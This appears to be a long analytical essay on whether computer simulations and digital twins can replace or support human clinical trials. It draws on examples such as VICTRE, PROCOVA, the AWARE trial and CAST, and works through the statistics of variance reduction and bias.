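Human trials also underrepresent large groups. Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA Made Simulation Admissible. The Hard Part Is Whose Simulation Counts* (2026) cites a review of 195 trials of high-risk implants in which women made up a median of 33% of participants, and 27% in trials of stents. The article is about adsilico, a Leeds company that raised £10 million in October 2026 and simulates implants inside synthetic hearts and blood vessels generated from anonymised scans. Its chief executive, Sheena Macpherson, who co-wrote the InSilicoUK report, argues that patients miss out on devices because nobody like them was in the trials.

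Simulation doesn't automatically fix these weaknesses of human trials. Rare diseases have few patients, so modellers lack data just as trials lack volunteers. A virtual patient with unusual traits will suffer a complication only if the model includes the mechanism that causes it. A large virtual population also isn't necessarily varied. VICTRE had nearly 3,000 virtual patients but only four breast sizes and one size for each type of tumour. The 400 women in the human trial probably varied more in both respects.

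Simulation may be better than nothing where no adequate trial is possible. At a London roundtable in September 2025, about 40 experts named children, pregnant women and people with rare diseases as groups for which Britain could pioneer these methods. The Academy of Medical Sciences' account of the meeting, *Regulating AI and computational models in clinical trials* (2025), adds that widespread adoption is "still some way off".

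### Cost and speed

A typical randomised trial of a cardiovascular device takes six to eight years and costs £40–80 million, according to InSilicoUK's website, yet the device may reach the market after tests on fewer than 500 people. For drugs, *Machine learning models for estimating counterfactuals in a single-arm inflammatory bowel disease* (2026) gives a median cost of about $41,000 per participant in the trials that led to approval. At that price, leaving out a control group of 200 would save about $8 million, before subtracting the cost of building and testing the model that replaces it.

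The best-known example of savings is Medtronic's Micra pacemaker. The company says simulation let it test the device on 256 fewer people, saved it $10 million and brought the pacemaker to market two years earlier. The $10 million is plausible, as it equals about $39,000 for each person not enrolled. Medtronic adds that 10,000 patients received the pacemaker during those two years, which supporters can fairly count as a benefit of the earlier launch. But these figures come from the company, and it still ran a human trial.

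Badano estimates that VICTRE used a third of the resources of the human trial and took 1.75 years instead of about four. The resource estimate is hard to reconcile with his own breakdown, in which the two trials needed similar amounts of researchers' time and the computing was about as expensive as running the human trial, including recruitment. He leaves out the cost of clinics and ethics reviews, and including it would favour simulation.

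The larger saving probably comes with the second trial, because most of VICTRE's 1.75 years went on designing and building it. Badano says that once the software is in place, generating the patients, taking the images and analysing them typically takes 24 hours. A company can therefore test each new version of a device on the same virtual patients, or test one it hasn't built yet. This matters most for software, which developers may update many times before a human trial of the original version is complete. Repeating a trial of a medical AI tool this way would also require virtual clinicians to act on its advice.

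Quick repetition also helps designers find out why something fails. Viceconti and colleagues complain that human trials can show that a product is unsafe or useless but rarely how to improve it, so companies may abandon products that need only a small change. Frangi and colleagues describe a hip implant that carried an unacceptable risk of breaking the thigh bone, and conventional tests could not explain why. A model built from a library of CT scans showed which bone shapes were responsible, and surgeons have since used the redesigned implant in more than 5,400 operations.

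Both groups point out that the aerospace industry relies heavily on simulation to develop and test its products. Frangi and colleagues concede that medicine is harder. Engineers can often specify their systems exactly, but biologists must reverse-engineer the body with only a partial understanding of its parts, and no two bodies are alike.

### Giving one patient both treatments

The simulation company Nova advertises that its platform can run the same virtual patient with and without a treatment, so individual patients "can be their own control" (*A platform to simulate trials and foster collaboration*). Nova's *The power of synthetic control arms* suggests that digital twins may be more rigorous than a real control group, because real controls are different people from the patients who get the treatment.

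The statistical advantage is large. Suppose that blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, and that a drug lowers it by 5 mmHg on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If 100 patients take the drug and 100 others take a placebo, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 2.1 mmHg, mostly because the patients' blood pressures differed to begin with. If a modeller simulates 100 patients twice and averages the differences, the standard error is $3/\sqrt{100} = 0.3$ mmHg. A human trial would need about 5,000 people in each group to match that. (If the simulator draws events at random, the modeller also has to use the same random numbers in both runs, or average over many runs. Otherwise the two outcomes would differ even for a drug that does nothing.)

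But this removes only the noise from differences between patients. Let $b_1$ be the simulator's average error for treated patients and $b_0$ its average error for untreated ones. Then, apart from sampling noise,

$$\text{simulated effect} = \text{true effect} + (b_1 - b_0).$$

An error that affects both runs equally cancels out when they are compared. Badano relies on this when he argues that simulation is well suited to comparing two imaging machines. For example, VICTRE's software inserted the tumours after compressing the breast and so ignored how a tumour distorts the tissue around it, but this should affect both machines' images in similar ways. Other errors can bias the comparison. VICTRE's patients never moved, and one of the machines needs a much longer scan because it takes a three-dimensional image. Movement would probably have blurred that machine's images more, so leaving it out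 may have made the machine's results look better than they should.

When a simulation compares a drug with no treatment, errors about the drug cannot cancel, because only one of the two runs includes the drug. Ion channels, for example, are pores through which charged particles enter and leave cells. To simulate a drug that blocks one type of channel in a virtual heart, modellers typically multiply that channel's conductance by the fraction of channels the drug leaves open (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*). If the drug also blocks a second type of channel that the modellers left out, the error affects only the treated run, so all of it ends up in the estimated effect.

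In the blood pressure example, suppose the body partly compensates for the drug, so the true effect is only 2 mmHg, and the model omits this response. The simulated trial would still show a reduction of 5 mmHg, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 mmHg. The human trial's margin would be about 4 mmHg, too wide to show whether the drug works, but its estimates would centre on the true effect.

Real patients can sometimes be their own controls too. Each woman in the mammography trial was scanned on both machines, and people with a stable chronic condition can take two drugs one after the other. This is impossible with an operation or a fatal disease, which is where a simulated second outcome is most tempting and hardest to check.

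Modellers can, however, check the second outcome for a group. *Validation of a virtual patient and virtual trials method for accurate prediction* used data from 211 patients in Liège whose doctors had used insulin to control their blood sugar, aiming for a low target in 142 and a higher one in the other 69. The researchers fitted a virtual patient to each real one, simulated it under the other group's protocol, and compared the results with that group's actual results. The simulated results came within 1% to 10% of the real ones. This is good evidence that the model can predict what happens when doctors change the insulin target. But the test needed real patients on both protocols, so it cannot be done for a drug that nobody has taken.

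Running both treatments on the same virtual patient can also suggest who will benefit. Frangi and colleagues describe the trial in *In silico clinical trials for pediatric orphan diseases*, which simulated 200 virtual subjects with a rare childhood disorder of the shin bone, each with and without a protein that stimulates bone growth. The disease became less severe on average, but the response varied widely, and the researchers used machine learning to separate the subjects who benefited from those who did not respond or got worse. A conventional trial with separate groups cannot sort participants this way because each person's outcome is seen under only one treatment. However, the virtual subjects came from a model of bone healing in mice, so the categories are untested hypotheses about children.

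### Later studies, control groups and whole trials

The case for replacing a human trial with a simulation is strongest when the product has already been tested in people. A company that has completed a trial of a heart valve could check its model against the results, then simulate a new size or a small design change instead of running another trial. Supporters also propose simulating the later years of a trial so that it can end sooner, although this would miss any late complication that the model does not include.

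Replacing only the control group is riskier, but real patients still receive the treatment, so the trial can reveal side effects that nobody predicted. Without real controls, it is harder to tell whether the treatment caused those effects. If a simulation replaces the whole trial, there are no human results for the product.

Supporters therefore favour replacing whole trials mainly for products with low risk or well-understood physics. Badano limits his case largely to comparisons between imaging technologies, and says a new technology with no comparator would need much stronger validation. Balmus and colleagues consider device simulations more mature than drug simulations, because a device's action on an organ is easier to model. They regard simulated trials as a complement to human ones, and note that the simulations they reviewed leave out missed doses, dosing errors and other medicines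 that patients take.

In 2020, members of In Silico World, an online community of specialists, listed 46 ways simulation could contribute evidence for regulators. Eight involved replacing human trials. These included simulation-only trials for lower-risk devices, simulated dose-finding in place of phase 2, and conditional approval based on a simulated phase 3 trial, with the real trial to follow. The members found a published example of only one of the eight, a simulated study of the heart drug ivabradine.

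## The case for using simulation to support randomised trials

Many trial statisticians favour the more cautious position that models should only help plan a randomised trial or make its result more precise. The programme for the American Statistical Association workshop *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials with Digital Twins, In Silico control, RWD* (2026) says that simulated trials complement real ones but "do not fully replace them".

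Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025), in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, turn this position into a rule for common diseases. An analysis that uses AI or outside data can be the main evidence for a drug only if it keeps a randomised comparison, and if the researchers state its key assumption in advance and have some way to check it. A more sophisticated model does not make up for failing to meet any of these conditions.

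### Adjusting for a predicted outcome

The most established method of this kind is prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA. A covariate is a characteristic recorded before treatment, such as age. Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*, set out the method at Unlearn.AI, a company that makes digital twins for trials. It works as follows:

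1. The modellers collect records of past patients who received a placebo or standard care, and train a model to predict their outcomes from their covariates.
2. They test the model on other past patients. The correlation $\rho$ between predicted and actual outcomes tells them how many people the new trial needs.
3. They lock the model, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the new trial's results.
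4. The model gives every patient in the new trial a prognostic score $S_i$, which is the outcome it expects for that patient without the drug. Patients in both groups get one.
5. When the trial ends, the statisticians fit the equation

$$Y_i = \alpha + \tau T_i + \beta S_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $Y_i$ is the patient's actual outcome, $T_i$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for controls, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The estimate of $\tau$ is the treatment effect.

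Schuler and colleagues point out that trials have long adjusted for simpler scores of this type, such as the Framingham score for heart disease risk.

### Why the variance falls by $\rho^2$

Suppose a trial splits $n$ patients equally between a drug and a placebo, and the outcome has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within each group. The variance of the difference between the two averages is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}.$$

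A score with correlation $\rho$ accounts for a share $\rho^2$ of the variation between patients. The equation above removes that share, so the variance of the estimated effect becomes

$$\frac{4\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}{n}.$$

A trial with $(1-\rho^2)\,n$ patients and a score is therefore as precise as one with $n$ patients and no score. (This assumes a fairly large trial and a score that predicts equally well in both groups.)

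In a blood pressure trial with 400 patients and a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, the standard error of the estimated effect without a score is $15\sqrt{2/200} = 1.5$ mmHg. A score with $\rho = 0.5$ removes a quarter of the variance, which lowers the standard deviation to about 13 mmHg. A trial with 300 patients then has the same standard error, $13\sqrt{2/150} \approx 1.5$ mmHg.

Because the saving depends on the square of the correlation, weak scores save very little.

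| Correlation $\rho$ | Variance removed | Patients needed instead of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 384 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 364 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 300 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 204 |

Schuler and colleagues expect savings of 10% to 30%, based on what they call "folk wisdom" among biostatisticians about how much of the variation a good model can explain.

### What happens when the score is poor

The adjusted estimate equals

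$$(\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0) - \hat\beta\,(\bar S_1 - \bar S_0),$$

where the bars stand for group averages. Suppose blood pressure ends up 3 mmHg lower in the treated group, but chance had given that group patients whose predicted pressure was 2 mmHg higher. If $\hat\beta$ is 1, the adjusted estimate is a reduction of 5 mmHg.

If the model predicts 10 mmHg too much for everyone, both groups' average scores rise by 10 and the difference between them stays the same. If the scores are pure noise, $\hat\beta$ will be close to zero, and so will the correction. Whatever the scores measure, random assignment gives both groups the same average score over repeated trials, so the correction doesn't bias the estimate. With a virtual control group, an error of 10 mmHg in the predicted average changes the estimated effect by 10 mmHg.

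This protection depends on using only information from before treatment. If the score included a blood pressure reading taken a month into the trial, for example, the drug might already have lowered it, and the adjustment would remove part of the drug's effect from the estimate.

In a webinar held by the MRCT Center (2026), a Harvard-affiliated research group, Daniele Bertolini of Unlearn.AI said that a useless score uses up one degree of freedom in the analysis. That is roughly the information from one patient. The loss is much larger if the company has already shrunk the trial because it expected the score to work. Suppose the 400-patient trial had a 90% chance of detecting the drug's effect. With 300 patients and a useless score, the chance is 80%, so the risk of missing a drug that works doubles.

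Schuler and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true effect. They trained a model on 10,000 simulated past patients, used it in a simulated trial of 500, and repeated the process 10,000 times. The table gives the average squared error of the estimated effect.

| Scenario | No adjustment | Ordinary covariates | Covariates and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariates affect the outcome in a curved way | 0.076 | 0.051 | 0.017 |
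| Covariates affect the outcome in a straight line | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Curved, and past patients differ from new ones | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

In the first scenario, the score cut the error by two thirds compared with ordinary adjustment. In the second, it added nothing, because ordinary regression can already fit a straight line. In the third, the model was trained on the wrong kind of patients, and the score lost nearly all of its advantage but did no harm.

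### The AWARE trial

AbbVie's AWARE trial randomly assigned 453 people with early Alzheimer's disease to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug tilavonemab for 96 weeks. After it ended, researchers from AbbVie and Unlearn.AI worked out what a prognostic score would have added. Yang and colleagues report that the model that produced the score was trained on data from 6,736 people in earlier trials and observational studies. The score lowered the unexplained variance in the patients' cognitive and functional decline by 9% to 15%.

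*Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology on reduction of treatment effect* (Wang, Florian and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference abstract, gives the correlations as 0.36 for CDR-SB, a rating of cognition and everyday functioning, and 0.31 for ADAS-Cog 14, a set of cognitive tests. Squaring them gives 13% and 10%, but the abstract reports a saving in patients of only 5% to 10%.

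The same gain can sound larger when a company expresses it as a share of the control group. In an interview with NeurologyLive, the supplier of the digital twins put the reduction in AbbVie's phase 2 study at up to 15% of all patients, or up to 26% of the controls. In a trial with two groups of 500, these figures would mean up to 150 fewer patients overall or up to 130 fewer controls.

In *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes*, Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues (2026), who work at Unlearn.AI and the trial contractor Parexel, use AWARE to plan a hypothetical phase 3 trial. In three other Alzheimer's trials that the model had not seen in training, the variance reduction ranged from 1.8% to 30.9%, and the highest figure came from only 46 patients. Smith and colleagues reduce the planned enrolment by 10%, from 1,000 patients to 900. If the score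 proved useless, the trial's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) would fall from 90% to about 87%.

This plan is cautious, but the 10% is based mainly on the CDR-SB results. The imaginary trial must also succeed on ADAS-Cog 14 after 18 months, and the score removed only 4.5% of the variance in that outcome in AWARE. By the formula above, power on that outcome would be about 88%, which is a small loss. Smith and colleagues also recommend checking the score partway through the trial. Statisticians can do this without knowing who got the drug, and the company can enrol more patients if the correlation is lower than expected.

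### How much of the gain comes from AI

Ordinary covariates can provide much of the same benefit as a prognostic score. Schuler and colleagues reanalysed a trial of DHA, a fatty acid, in 402 people with Alzheimer's disease. Without adjustment, the 95% margin of error on the main cognitive outcome was 2.02 points. Adjusting for 37 covariates reduced it to 1.72, and adding the score reduced it to 1.69. The covariates removed about 27% of the variance, and the score removed another 3 percentage points. However, trials hardly ever adjust for 37 covariates, and a score combines their information into a single number.

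A planner would more likely compare the score with the best single covariate. In the historical data, the score correlated with the outcome at 0.44, and one part of the patients' initial cognitive test correlated with it at 0.39. Schuler and colleagues calculate that the score could have reduced the DHA trial from 402 patients to 321. By the same formula, that part of the test alone would have reduced it to about 340.

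*How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?* (Shao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of adjustment on data from 50 real trials with 29,094 participants. Adjustment reduced the variance by a median of 13.3% for continuous outcomes and 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes, and simple regression did at least as well as machine learning. This is not a direct test of PROCOVA, because the machine-learning methods learned only from each trial's own data, while a prognostic model can learn from thousands of earlier patients. But the 13.3% reduction is about as large as the gain in AWARE, and it needed no historical data.

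*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, a review of AI in dementia research, describes an independent method that predicts each patient's outcome from the most similar past patients. This method reduced the number of patients a trial needs by about as much as the digital twins did. The benefit therefore seems to come from having a reasonable forecast, and a model that generates whole virtual patients may not be necessary.

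### What the European Medicines Agency accepted

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has accepted PROCOVA for the main analysis of randomised phase 2 and phase 3 trials with continuous outcomes. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) also lets companies use the prognostic score to justify enrolling fewer patients, provided they allow for uncertainty about how well it will predict outcomes and keep the trial large enough for its other purposes.

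The opinion covers the statistical method but not any particular model. The agency declined to approve a standard procedure for building models because it could not foresee whether their predictions would succeed in every disease. It warns that complex models can overfit, learning quirks of the old data that don't recur, and that old records may mislead once standard treatment has changed. Companies should also check that PROCOVA beats ordinary adjustment. PROCOVA's weights come from past patients and stay fixed, whereas ordinary regression fits its weights to the new trial, which may work better if the new patients differ from the past ones.

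The opinion does not cover yes-or-no outcomes or trials without a randomised control group. For yes-or-no outcomes, even a strong predictor may add little precision because its contributions in the two groups can offset each other, according to *Quantifying and calibrating precision gain from covariate adjustment in clinical trials* (2026). In the United States, FDA guidance from 2023 recommends adjusting for covariates chosen in advance. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development*, this leaves room for locked prognostic scores.

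European regulators still see few of these scores. Some of their statisticians met industry statisticians in May 2026, according to minutes posted by EFSPI (2026), a federation of statisticians in the drug industry. The regulators objected that a score combining many measurements is hard to interpret. Some also doubted that trials should shrink at all, since researchers need enough patients to study side effects and subgroups. The industry statisticians asked why a score has to be interpretable if its only purpose is precision. They added that companies otherwise make trials smaller by admitting a narrower range of patients or changing the outcome they measure, which may be worse.

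The industry's argument about interpretation is more convincing, because the randomised comparison is valid whatever the score means. The regulators' point about size is harder to answer, since a prognostic score doesn't help detect unexpected side effects. But making a trial 10% smaller only slightly reduces the chance of detecting one. If a side effect affects one treated patient in 200, a trial with 500 treated patients has a 92% chance of seeing at least one case, and a trial with 450 has a 90% chance. A company can avoid this reduction by removing patients only from the control group.

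### Rehearsing the trial

Designers can also simulate a trial thousands of times before the first patient enrols. The share of simulated trials that find an effect estimates the trial's power if the simulated drug works, and its false-positive rate if the drug does nothing.

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg, the standard deviation is 15 mmHg, and each group has 200 patients. Out of 10,000 simulated trials, about 9,150 will find a statistically significant effect, so the power is about 92%. If a fifth of the treated patients stop taking the drug and get no benefit from it, the power drops to about 76%, and the designers can see that they need more patients or a better way to keep people on treatment.

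To estimate the false-positive rate, the designers set the drug's effect to zero. With a single test at the end and the usual 5% threshold, about 500 of the 10,000 trials will falsely show an effect. If the company also tests the data halfway through and stops when the result is significant, the number rises to about 830, because each trial has two chances of a false positive. Lowering the threshold to 2.9% at both tests brings it back to about 500.

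Statisticians can solve examples this simple with formulas. They need simulation when a design combines several complications, such as missed visits, early stopping and doses that change during the trial. Traditional simulations draw patients from standard statistical distributions. AbbVie's Yang suggests replacing those distributions with models trained on individual patients' records. Such models might, for example, reproduce a tendency of sicker patients to drop out.

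Simulating a trial beforehand can also help researchers choose its outcome. *Rationale for the selection of dual primary endpoints in prevention studies* describes simulations for trials in healthy people with a genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease. The modellers generated virtual people with realistic combinations of age, education, genes and cognitive scores, then simulated when each would develop cognitive impairment or dementia. They used the results to help choose what the real trials should measure.

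Designers can estimate a false-positive rate without knowing whether the drug works, because they set its effect to zero. To estimate power, they have to guess the effect. If the blood pressure drug lowers pressure by 3 mmHg rather than 5, the power of the 400-patient trial is about 52%, even if all the patients take it. Simulation cannot show which figure is right. A wrong guess may leave the trial too small to detect a real effect reliably, but it does not make a useless drug more likely to look effective.

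When a simulation is used to promote a new method, its results also depend on how closely the simulated patients resemble real ones. For example, Andrews and Collins (2025), in *A digital twin technique using external observational data to reduce sample sizes*, simulated trials modelled on the one that led to the approval of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, and found that pairing each participant with a similar person from an observational study increased power.

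### Whether the savings are too small

Supporters of replacement can fairly answer that such savings are modest. Cutting a trial from 1,000 patients to 900 would save about $4 million of $41 million, at the median cost per participant given earlier. If recruitment takes 16 months, it would end less than two months sooner, and follow-up would take just as long. About 450 people would still receive a placebo.

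Small savings matter more when patients are scarce. *How to improve statistical power in a trial with SCA2 patients* reports that PROCOVA and two related methods narrowed the margin of error in a trial for a rare inherited brain disease. For common diseases, better models would help, but halving a trial's size requires a correlation of 0.71, about twice what the AWARE model achieved for CDR-SB. Some of the variation between patients comes from imprecise tests and from events after the trial begins, and no model can predict that variation from baseline data.

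Larger savings therefore require letting the model supply some of the outcomes. In *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials*, van der Schaar, Peck and colleagues (2025), a group that includes academics and employees of several large drug companies, propose control groups with a minimum number of real patients and virtual patients in the remaining places. They also note that regulators usually require two pivotal trials, the large studies on which approval rests, and suggest that simulating whole trials could make the second trial unnecessary.

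Skipping a second pivotal trial would save far more than 10%, since by their account a phase 3 trial often costs over $500 million. But regulators ask for the second trial partly in case the first succeeded by luck. A simulator calibrated on the first trial would reproduce a lucky result. To provide an independent check, it would have to predict the drug's effect without using that trial's results.

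## The case against substituting simulated results

Sceptics' main objection is that a simulation cannot test its own assumptions, and the problem of the lucky trial is one case of this. If the assumptions about a drug are wrong, running the simulation again will not reveal the error. A trial in real people can, because the way their bodies respond to the drug does not depend on those assumptions.

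### Working out what the model already assumes

In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations are Inferences and not Experiments*, the philosophers Beisbart and Norton (2012) argue that a simulation that uses random numbers derives conclusions from premises, much as a mathematician does on paper. They argue that the randomness opens "no new epistemic channels", meaning no new way of learning about the world. Simulated trials use random numbers in this way when they sample patients.

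Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, agrees that a simulation contains no information beyond its assumptions, but argues that people can still learn something new from it. A man who knows his height, his weight and the formula for body mass index gains no really new knowledge by calculating his own, but someone who reads a weather forecast does, because she has neither the measurements nor the physics behind it. Parker compares the forecast to a pathologist telling a patient that a tumour is benign. The patient hasn't seen the medical evidence, but the pathologist's word is a good sign that it exists. Parker calls this kind of sign higher-order evidence. The results of a randomised trial can be first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether a drug works.

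The pathologist's opinion is useful evidence only if the pathologist is usually right about such tumours. Forecasters can compare their predictions with the weather every day, and Parker notes that a system may be reliable for one airport but not for all the major airports in Europe. Similarly, if a simulator has correctly predicted the effects of ten similar blood pressure drugs, there is some reason to trust its prediction for an eleventh, but much less for a drug that works in a new way. Building that record requires trials in people. The sceptics' central argument therefore applies to every simulator, but it matters less where the assumptions have already been tested against real data.

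### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Hospitals began monitoring and treating these beats in the late 1960s because doctors thought they could lead to fatal rhythms, according to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*. Survivors with extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and drugs could suppress the beats, so doctors treated them for two decades without evidence that this saved lives.

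A pilot study of 500 patients compared four drugs with a placebo. According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the pilot showed that a larger trial was feasible but was too small to measure any effect on deaths. The full trial, CAST, was double-blind and began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987.

By March 1989, CAST had recruited 2,309 heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, choosing from encainide, flecainide and moricizine. They achieved this intended effect in 1,727 patients (75%) and randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of 10 months.

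| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 22 patients who took them. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of death ran from 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped giving both drugs and continued the trial with moricizine. In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye call the result "especially surprising" because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an arrhythmia.

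Suppose a modeller had simulated CAST in 1986 using the beliefs of the time. In the model, 3% of patients die within ten months if the extra beats continue, but only 1.5% if a drug suppresses them. With 100,000 virtual patients in each group, the simulated trial would show that the drug lowers the death rate by 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.13 points. In the real trial, the drugs raised it by 4.6 points. A model trained on hospital records could have produced the same error if patients with fewer extra beats lived longer because their hearts were less damaged.

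Supporters of simulation can reply that CAST discredited a surrogate, and that the doctors who relied on it were not using computer models. A detailed model of damaged heart muscle might have shown these drugs causing dangerous rhythms, but its builders would have needed to know which details mattered. Even after the trial, the CAST investigators could not explain the extra deaths.

People can also misread a real trial. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes one in which 48 patients with a suspected heart attack received the drug lorcainide and 47 received a placebo. Within six weeks, nine patients on lorcainide and one on the placebo had died. The investigators still called lorcainide "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent". At week six, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients with heart recordings had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo, but the patients who had died could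 not be recorded. Later readers could spot the problem because the trial had counted the deaths, which a simulation would not have produced if it left out whatever killed these patients.

Trials can also reveal unexpected benefits. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, a review of heart drug safety, attributes the widespread use of beta-blockers in heart failure to surprising trial results. A simulator built on what was believed before those trials might have led a company to abandon the drugs.

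### Harms that nobody modelled

If a drug damages the liver of one patient in 1,000, and the model simulates the heart but not the liver, no number of virtual patients will reveal the damage. A trial with 1,000 treated patients has a 63% chance of including at least one case.

The best reply to this argument is that trials miss rare harms too. There is a 37% chance that no case occurs in this trial, and a simulation can do better if researchers already know the mechanism behind the harm. If they don't, only a trial has any chance of detecting it, even if that chance is small. In either case, doctors have to keep watching for harms after approval.

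This objection is most obvious for mechanistic models, which leave out most of the body. It also applies to models trained on health records. Such a model may generate liver damage at the usual rate, but it has no data linking the damage to a drug that is not in the records.

In *Complementary roles of virtual and real trials in medicine*, Samei, Vancoillie and colleagues (2026) reply more broadly that randomised trials are also simplified models, which assume that participants represent the people who will use the treatment, and that trials may be too short or measure the wrong outcomes. The CAST investigators, for example, wrote that they did not know whether their result applied to other patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises doctors for later extending the result to many other heart conditions without direct evidence.

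Philosophers call this a question of external validity, meaning whether a result holds for people outside the study, while internal validity is whether it is right for the people in it. O'Brien, Masotti and Cartwright (2026), in *A Philosophical Introduction to In-Silico Clinical Trials*, use both ideas to compare simulated trials with real ones. Randomisation strongly supports only internal validity, so a mechanistic model may help researchers judge whether a trial's result will hold elsewhere. This supports using simulation alongside trials, but a simulation that replaces a trial must also establish internal validity. Samei and colleagues mostly favour combining the two, though they accept substitution in some cases, and they warn that poorly validated digital twins "risk detachment from empirical reality".

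### New mechanisms and missing patients

Maddy Parsons, a professor at King's College London, writes in Clinical Leader's *Before AI Can Transform Clinical Trials, It Needs More Patient Data* that AI "cannot uncover information that has never been collected". This is a particular problem for drugs that work in a new way, because there are no earlier trials of similar drugs to learn from. Modellers generally rely on such trials, which often have few patients, according to *Critical Appraisal and Future Challenges of Artificial Intelligence and Anticancer Drug Development*.

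It is easier to predict how patients will do without a new drug than with it, because past patients went without it. Even so, in *Digital Googols and the Future of Clinical Learning*, the trial statisticians at Berry Consultants answer "Yes and no" to the question of whether anyone can predict a control patient's outcome.

A mechanistic model can at least be run for a new drug, but the modeller still has to know how much the drug's target contributes to the disease. Researchers often understand too little about how what they can easily measure relates to the outcomes that matter to patients, a problem the Timmerman Report, a biotechnology publication, calls the "epistemic opacity of biology". Simulators have sometimes failed to predict drug effects for this reason.

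Supporters can fairly ask why simulators should face a stricter standard than animal tests. Regulators accept animal tests even though "most animal results simply do not translate" to people, as the science writer Ruxandra Teslo writes in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. This is a strong argument for replacing animal tests. *In silico clinical trials for pediatric orphan diseases* reports that the FDA has accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials for testing the software that controls an artificial pancreas.

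The comparison with animal testing is a weaker argument for replacing human trials, because animal tests normally precede those trials and do not replace them. Even an excellent animal model leaves much uncertain until a drug is tested in people. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and tests in these rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs unusually well. Teslo reports that 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% across diseases, so about one in six osteoporosis trials still fails at that stage.

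Animal experiments also have an advantage over simulations. *Why computer simulations are not inferences*, a reply to Beisbart and Norton, argues that simulations are "surrogate experiments", which researchers knowingly perform on something other than the real target. A rat is a surrogate too, but nobody programmed its physiology, so it can react to a drug in ways the experimenters did not expect.

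A simulator may also lack data on certain kinds of patient. *Computational modelling of biological systems now and then* explains that when modellers sample new virtual anatomies from a set of scans, the new shapes have the same statistical distribution as the scans. Suppose 2% of people have an unusual branch in an artery. A set of 50 scans has a 36% chance of including no one with the branch. If modellers then generated 10,000 virtual patients from those scans, the branch would probably be missing from all of them.

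Human trials have the same weakness, and modellers can add unusual anatomies they know about. This works best in mechanistic models, provided the equations still hold for the added patients.

### Does better physics make devices safe to simulate?

The central argument is weaker for devices, because metal fatigue and heat are better understood than cancer, and decades of measurements support the equations for them. A simulation may well be enough to show whether a new version of an implant will break.

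A model can simulate a treatment's physical effect accurately without predicting whether patients will live longer. SERVE-HF, a randomised trial, tested a machine that steadies breathing in people with heart failure whose breathing repeatedly paused during sleep. More patients died of cardiovascular causes with the machine than without it. *Effects of Adaptive Servo-Ventilation on Nocturnal Ventricular Arrhythmia in Heart Failure Patients*, which analysed heart recordings from seven centres, suggests that something other than abnormally fast heart rhythms may have caused the deaths. It also mentions a German registry in which patients who used this therapy did not have higher mortality. A perfect model of the airflow would not have predicted the deaths in SERVE-HF, and a model trained on that registry might have missed them too.

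### Secret models and commercial interests

A company can run a simulated trial under twenty defensible sets of assumptions and submit the most favourable result. It could hardly afford to run twenty phase 3 trials and choose among them in the same way. Outsiders cannot detect the selection if the company keeps its model and the other runs secret.

A company can also benefit from the false precision of large virtual populations. Nova advertises an "unlimited number of virtual patients" in *Can equations capture how our bodies work?*. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, a simulated trial with 200,000 patients in each group would make a difference of 0.1 mmHg statistically significant. Readers can guard against this by ignoring significance tests and checking how much the result changes under other assumptions.

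Companies also have a stake in human trials, since they usually pay for trials of their own drugs. One advantage of simulation is that a regulator with the code can rerun a trial under different assumptions, whereas nobody can rerun a human trial on the same patients. Nova says its users can trace the data or assumptions behind any reading. That is harder with a large neural network, which even people with the code may struggle to interpret.

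Outsiders can also test a secret model by collecting its predictions before the results are known. In July 2026 the Danish company BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent drug trials, and by October it had been right about five of six, according to KSL. This kind of test is fair, but the sample is still small. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least five of six right 11% of the time.

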